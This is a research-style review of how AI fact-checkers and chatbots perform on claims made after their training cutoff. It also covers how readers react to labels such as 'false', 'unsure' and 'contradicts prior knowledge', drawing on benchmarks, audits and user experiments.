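In an invented example, a model's accuracy on sensational claims is always 95%, while its accuracy on other claims falls from 75% before the training cutoff to 50% after it. One fact-checking site starts to cover more sensational claims, and their share rises from 30% to 85%. The model's accuracy on that site's claims increases from 81% to about 88%. At another site, the model has lost the same amount of knowledge, but the share of sensational claims stays at 30% and accuracy drops from 81% to 63.5%.

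The two groups of claims in *RealFactBench* probably differ in a similar way. The dataset includes general-knowledge questions from older collections and rumours and news events from fact-checking sites. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 4.07% of the general-knowledge claims and 32.20% of the claims about events. If the older group contains more general-knowledge claims, some of the fall comes from the type of claim rather than the cutoff.

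He et al. make a fairer comparison because all their claims come from the same three months. They gave the six models web search and compared each model's performance on claims it could largely settle from earlier knowledge with its performance on the remaining claims. All six did worse on the remaining claims, by 2.22 to 11.34 points of macro-F1, and four had a statistically significant drop in accuracy, macro-F1 or both. A lack of relevant knowledge therefore seems to matter even when a model can search, although the effect is smaller than GPT-4o's drop in *RealFactBench*.

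None of these averages directly measures how often models reject true claims. Of the fact-checked claims that Guo and colleagues analysed, 76.3% were false and only 4.3% were true, with the rest unclear. In one of He and colleagues' tests, 105 of 154 claims were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have been 68.18% accurate, compared with 63.64% for the most accurate of the six models.

He and colleagues also cite earlier work by Fontana and colleagues that found a decline after the cutoff only for real claims. A detector that tends to call unfamiliar claims false would produce this pattern. It would still catch false claims after the cutoff because it would reject more claims overall, whether real or false.

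### Evidence that arrives over time

For many claims, the missing evidence appears within days. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this delay, using 737 news events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about the events, and people checked them. Each model judged every claim three times, using the evidence available three days before the event's headline date, on that date and three days after it. The correct answer was "ambiguous" whenever the evidence could not settle a claim.

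The evidence was enough to refute 348 claims three days before the event, 1,390 on the day, and 1,443 three days later. So about a quarter of the false claims could be refuted in advance, and almost all of them by the day of the event. For widely reported events like these, a detector with search would not have to wait long to give a verdict.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The last row follows from the number of "ambiguous" claims at each stage.

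| Model | Three days before | Three days after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 69.4% |
| Always answering "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 33.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B kept giving verdicts when it had too little evidence. Llama-3.1-8B appears cautious in the first column, but it did poorly once the evidence was available, so it may not have been detecting missing evidence. GPT-5.2 did well at both stages, which more strongly suggests that its abstentions depended on the evidence it was given.

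The test's earliest stage comes before the event, and no stage covers the hours just after it, when the first reports are incomplete and fakes spread quickly. The test covers world news that Google News had picked up, but evidence about more local news, such as a village council's decisions, would take longer to appear.

### Chatbots in use

Public chatbots have repeated recent false claims in tests. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, multiple models answered with misinformation. This happened both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims, so a published correction did not always prevent an error. These examples don't show how often chatbots fail.

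For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, to write 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise.

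Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story less often than search engines did. A search counted as a failure if all the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the stories. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare.

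The result is encouraging for detectors with search, but every story in the test was false, so it could not show whether they wrongly reject true ones. Full Fact later ran a test that included ordinary factual questions, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report on it. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article, describes how researchers asked five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation, but their facts were not always up to date. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

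These tests also need a rule for counting refusals. *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated Russian propaganda in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard counted refusals and debunkings together as "No Misinformation", so the combined figure cannot show what happens when chatbots refuse less often.

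To measure that, an audit has to report refusals, debunkings and repeated falsehoods separately. In an invented example, a chatbot gets the same 100 questions about false stories two years in a row.

| | Refused | Debunked | Repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Second year | 10 | 60 | 30 |

Repeated falsehoods and debunkings both rise by half as refusals fall. If repeating a falsehood has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of a, the total penalty is 40a + 20 in the first year and 10a + 30 in the second, so the second year is better if a is greater than one third. These totals leave out the benefit of answering questions about true news, which an audit can measure only if it includes such questions.

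## How readers respond to "false" and "unsure"

A detector's correct label can still leave readers worse informed if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this with ChatGPT's fact checks of political news.

DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Half were true stories from mainstream outlets and half were false stories taken from the fact-checking site Snopes. Half of each kind favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. One group of participants reported whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only headlines, some saw ChatGPT's check under every headline, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a check written by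 a person. The researchers preregistered their predictions and main analysis, except for the human checks, which they added a year later at reviewers' request.

The researchers ran the ChatGPT checks in January 2023 with a version of GPT-3.5. They asked whether each headline's claim was likely to be true, then sorted the replies into three verdicts.

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
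| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT detected 90% of the false headlines, but that overstates how well it could judge news. In several replies, it gave its knowledge cutoff as 2021, and all 20 true headlines appeared in August or September 2022. Only three of the 14 false headlines with a known date come from 2022. Most of the false headlines were satire, such as one about Donald Trump threatening to sue the Founding Fathers, so ChatGPT could reject them using general knowledge.

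### What the checks did to belief

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower when ChatGPT's checks appeared under every headline (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +0.9), so the average effect may be zero. It was 0.3 points lower when people could click a button to see the checks. Human checks raised it by 18.1 points. Discernment in sharing changed by less than a point in both ChatGPT conditions, while human checks raised it by 9.0 points.

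The average combines opposite effects. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. The next table gives estimates for all five combinations, adjusted for age and education, so they differ slightly from these figures.

| Headline and verdict | Headlines | Change in belief (points) | Change in willingness to share (points) |
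|---|---|---|---|
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | +1.5 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | +7.8 |

Weighting each row by its number of headlines recovers the overall result:

[4(−12.0) + 13(1.2) + 3(4.8)] / 20 − [18(2.9) + 2(9.8)] / 20 ≈ −4.5

The wrongful rejections account for 2.4 points of lost discernment, and the two "unsure" false headlines account for 1.0. The largest part, 2.6 points, comes from people believing headlines slightly more often after ChatGPT correctly called them false. That increase may be noise, and DeVerna and colleagues leave it out of their main findings because a simpler comparison did not confirm it.

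If people had responded to the four true headlines wrongly labeled "false" as they did to the 13 true ones labeled "unsure", the loss would have been about 1.9 points instead of 4.5. This is the best available estimate of how much replacing a wrongful "false" with "unsure" helps readers, but it is based on four headlines.

People who chose to click for a check were 29 percentage points more likely than people who did not click to believe false headlines that the checker had correctly labeled false. This suggests that many readers who asked for a check disregarded a correct "false". It doesn't show that the checks caused belief, since people may be more likely to ask about stories they already find credible.

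### Accuracy or wording

DeVerna told PsyPost that the ChatGPT version in the study is outdated and that other models may give different results. A current model with search would make fewer mistakes on these headlines, which should prevent most of the harm from wrongly rejecting true ones. But even if every ChatGPT verdict had been right and readers had responded as in the table, discernment would have risen by 4.8 − 2.9 = 1.9 points, compared with 18.1 for human checks.

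So wording probably matters too. Each human check opened with "The above claim is True" or "The above claim is False" and then explained whether the publisher was trustworthy. ChatGPT's replies were long and hedged. Its "true" verdict on an article about Joe Biden's superfans was mostly about what the word "superfan" means. Other differences may also have contributed. The human checks were right about all 40 headlines, which may have made people trust them more, and different people saw them in a different year. The analysis also excluded more than half of the people in each belief condition because they failed an attention check.

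Almost all the benefit of the human checks came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.6 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. A cutoff label can't produce that benefit, because it replaces a mistaken "false" without confirming that the headline is true.

In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues also used OpenAI's API to test ChatGPT without the option to answer "unsure". Participants did not see these replies. With the original question, which allowed "unsure", ChatGPT called none of the true headlines false and 8 of the false ones. When it had to answer true or false, it called 13 true headlines false and 18 false ones. Allowing "unsure" kept it from wrongly rejecting 13 true headlines, but it also caught 10 fewer false ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the original data, reports 52% accuracy for the model because it counts "unsure" as wrong. Accuracy is 84% if only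 the headlines with a verdict are counted.

Other experiments have found readers more responsive when a machine labels something "false". In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), people scrolled through eight social media posts, four of them false. Warnings on the false posts lowered trust in them whether they came from other users, the platform, fact-checkers or an AI tool, and the AI warnings worked slightly better overall. The result shows that people heed an AI's "false" label, presumably even when it is wrong, though no true post in the experiment carried a warning. The subtitle of Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* makes a similar exception for when the models are "convincingly wrong".

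### "Disputed" and "lack of evidence"

The two false headlines that gained belief are weak evidence of how readers respond to "unsure". One said that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface, and the other that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for being too Mexican. ChatGPT replied to the second that "it is possible" for someone with racist views to want this, which a reader could easily take as support for the story. Neither reply mentions a training cutoff. Both also appeared among 38 other checks, 22 of which called a headline false, so readers may have taken "unsure" to mean that the headline had passed the check.

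A much larger experiment on short labels found the reverse. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, asked 11,145 young American adults to rate a rumour from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), showed them a randomly chosen fact-checking result, and asked again. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief by 0.21 points compared with showing no result, about as much as "Mostly False" did. Results showing that fact-checkers had given a full range of verdicts, or were sharply divided, made no significant difference.

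All ten rumours were unproven, so Park and colleagues could measure whether belief changed but not whether it became more accurate. Still, if readers take "not enough evidence" as a polite way of saying "false", a detector that switches to that label will do little to help true news. The damage may also last, because "Mostly True" moved people who began by doubting a rumour by 0.59 points, less than the 0.82 points that "Mostly False" moved believers.

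Among familiar labels, "disputed" is the closest in wording to "contradicts prior knowledge". According to the encyclopedia article *Fact checking*, a study led by Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College found that 29% of people believed false headlines without a tag, 19% with "disputed" and 16% with "rated false". "Disputed" therefore had about three quarters of the effect of "rated false". Blanchar and Norris (2024) conclude from earlier research that such tags have fairly small effects, which are larger when the tag is precise. A weaker label leaves more readers believing a false claim, but it does less damage when the detector flags a true one. The study's percentages cover only false headlines. If readers respond to true ones in the same way, "contradicts prior knowledge" would still reduce belief in a true claim about three quarters as much as "false" would.

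A label that isn't about truth can still lower belief in a claim. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not statistically significant. A cutoff label, which describes the model's training, could make readers doubt a claim in the same way.

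### Claims with no label at all

A detector that abstains can also show no label, and readers draw conclusions from that too. SciTechDaily reports an experiment in which participants considered sharing 29.8% of false stories when none had warnings. When some had warnings, participants considered sharing 16.1% of the false stories with warnings and 36.2% of those without. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, in which people assume that a story without a warning has passed a check.

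If a share L of false stories carries a warning and those two rates stay fixed, overall sharing of false stories falls only when

16.1L + 36.2(1 − L) < 29.8

which requires L to be above about 32%. The rates would probably change with L, so this is a rough guide. It does show how a detector could do harm by warning about a few old falsehoods and staying silent on the day's news.

Adding "verified" labels to some true stories removed the problem, and sharing of the stories labelled false dropped to 13.7%. A closed-book detector can verify few recent claims, but it can at least show when it has given no verdict. The experiment did not test whether readers would take this to mean that the claim has not passed a check.

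### When an AI admits uncertainty

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words. They could open links or search the web before deciding.

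| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Scores for each step reduced checking, perhaps because people felt they had already assessed the answer. Shading on words increased agreement. The single score did not significantly change agreement or checking, and no format improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's overconfidence may be partly responsible, since a score can't steer people away from a wrong answer if the score is high.

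*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result for hedged wording: people accepted fewer answers but were no more accurate. But Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." reduced it less. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better at predicting from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, even when high confidence meant that it was usually wrong. However, they received feedback after every prediction, which readers of breaking news rarely get.

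In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans responses to 18 questions. Some responses were correct, some were invented and, in most conditions, two or four were refusals. Some refusals gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. People rated invented answers as less accurate than correct ones, but found the invented answers more satisfying than refusals.

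When the system refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons people saw. Refusals also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so there is little reason to expect that withholding some verdicts will make readers trust a detector's other verdicts more. A detector checking today's news without search would have to use the cutoff label far more often than four times in 18.

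### Giving the reason

Readers should respond differently to "This may have happened after my training ended" than to "unsure". They can take "unsure" to mean that the detector examined the claim and found it doubtful, or that it found the claim plausible. A reader who understands the longer wording has no reason to change their mind about the claim, but does have a reason to look for a newer source.

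There is some indirect support for this. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* tested labels on 16 headlines, half of them true. The Decoder reports that the label caused scepticism when it had no definition, or when the definition said AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The scepticism disappeared when the definition said AI had only improved the style. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which showing where and why an AI might fail helped people more than general explanations of its reasoning.

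Ten of the 40 ChatGPT replies in DeVerna and colleagues' material mention the model's knowledge cutoff, including three of the four that wrongly called a true headline false. One stated that, as of its cutoff in 2021, Trump had made no recent public statement about pardoning Capitol rioters. He had promised the pardons in September 2022. The cutoff was the right reason to give no verdict, but the reply reads as a denial, and the researchers coded it as "false". Belief in the four wrongly rejected headlines fell by 12.8 points on average, so mentioning a cutoff does not seem to stop readers from doubting a true claim when the rest of the reply treats the model's ignorance as evidence against it.

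Nobody appears to have tested the cutoff label on readers. In one of the two closest designs, from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an AI fact-checker explains its uncertainty by pointing to agreements and disagreements between a claim and two passages of evidence. The other, from *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), tells some people that a platform's labels can be wrong, then asks how willing they are to verify four posts.

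A direct test would need true and false claims from after a model's release, matched for subject and for how surprising they are. It should avoid satire, which readers can reject without help. Each participant would see one of these wordings on all the claims:

- no label
- "False"
- "Unsure"
- "Contradicts what the model learned"
- "This may have happened after the model's training ended in June 2026"
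- the same sentence, followed by "The model would not know either way"
- the general disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", which *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* used as one of its conditions

A study can separate the effect of each wording from the detector's accuracy by showing it on both true and false claims. DeVerna and colleagues could not do this because ChatGPT's wording depended on the headline. Researchers running such a study would have to tell participants afterwards which claims were true, especially participants who saw "false" on real news.

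The test should measure people's belief in a claim when they first see the label, whether they then open a search tool, and their belief after using it. Before any search, a good cutoff label should leave belief in both true and false claims unchanged. Measuring only discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, would not detect a failure here, since a label that lowered both by 10 points would leave the gap unchanged.

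DeVerna and colleagues' results imply that discernment varies between people with a standard deviation of about 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two wordings, each would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 / 5)² ≈ 564 people

or about 4,000 for all seven. The original groups had between 241 and 311. If attention checks fail as often as they did then, the researchers would have to recruit more than twice as many.

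Belief after the search matters because searching can mislead people when a story is new. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* describes experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues on news less than 48 hours old. In the first experiment, which had 3,006 American participants, those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, and later experiments gave consistent results. Searching sometimes led people to low-quality sites that repeated the story. By contrast, people using Google in Chen and colleagues' test with NBC stories made almost no mistakes. Researchers could therefore run the proposed experiment twice with the same claims, on the day they appear and a week later, to test whether "look for a recent report" is already good advice on the first day.
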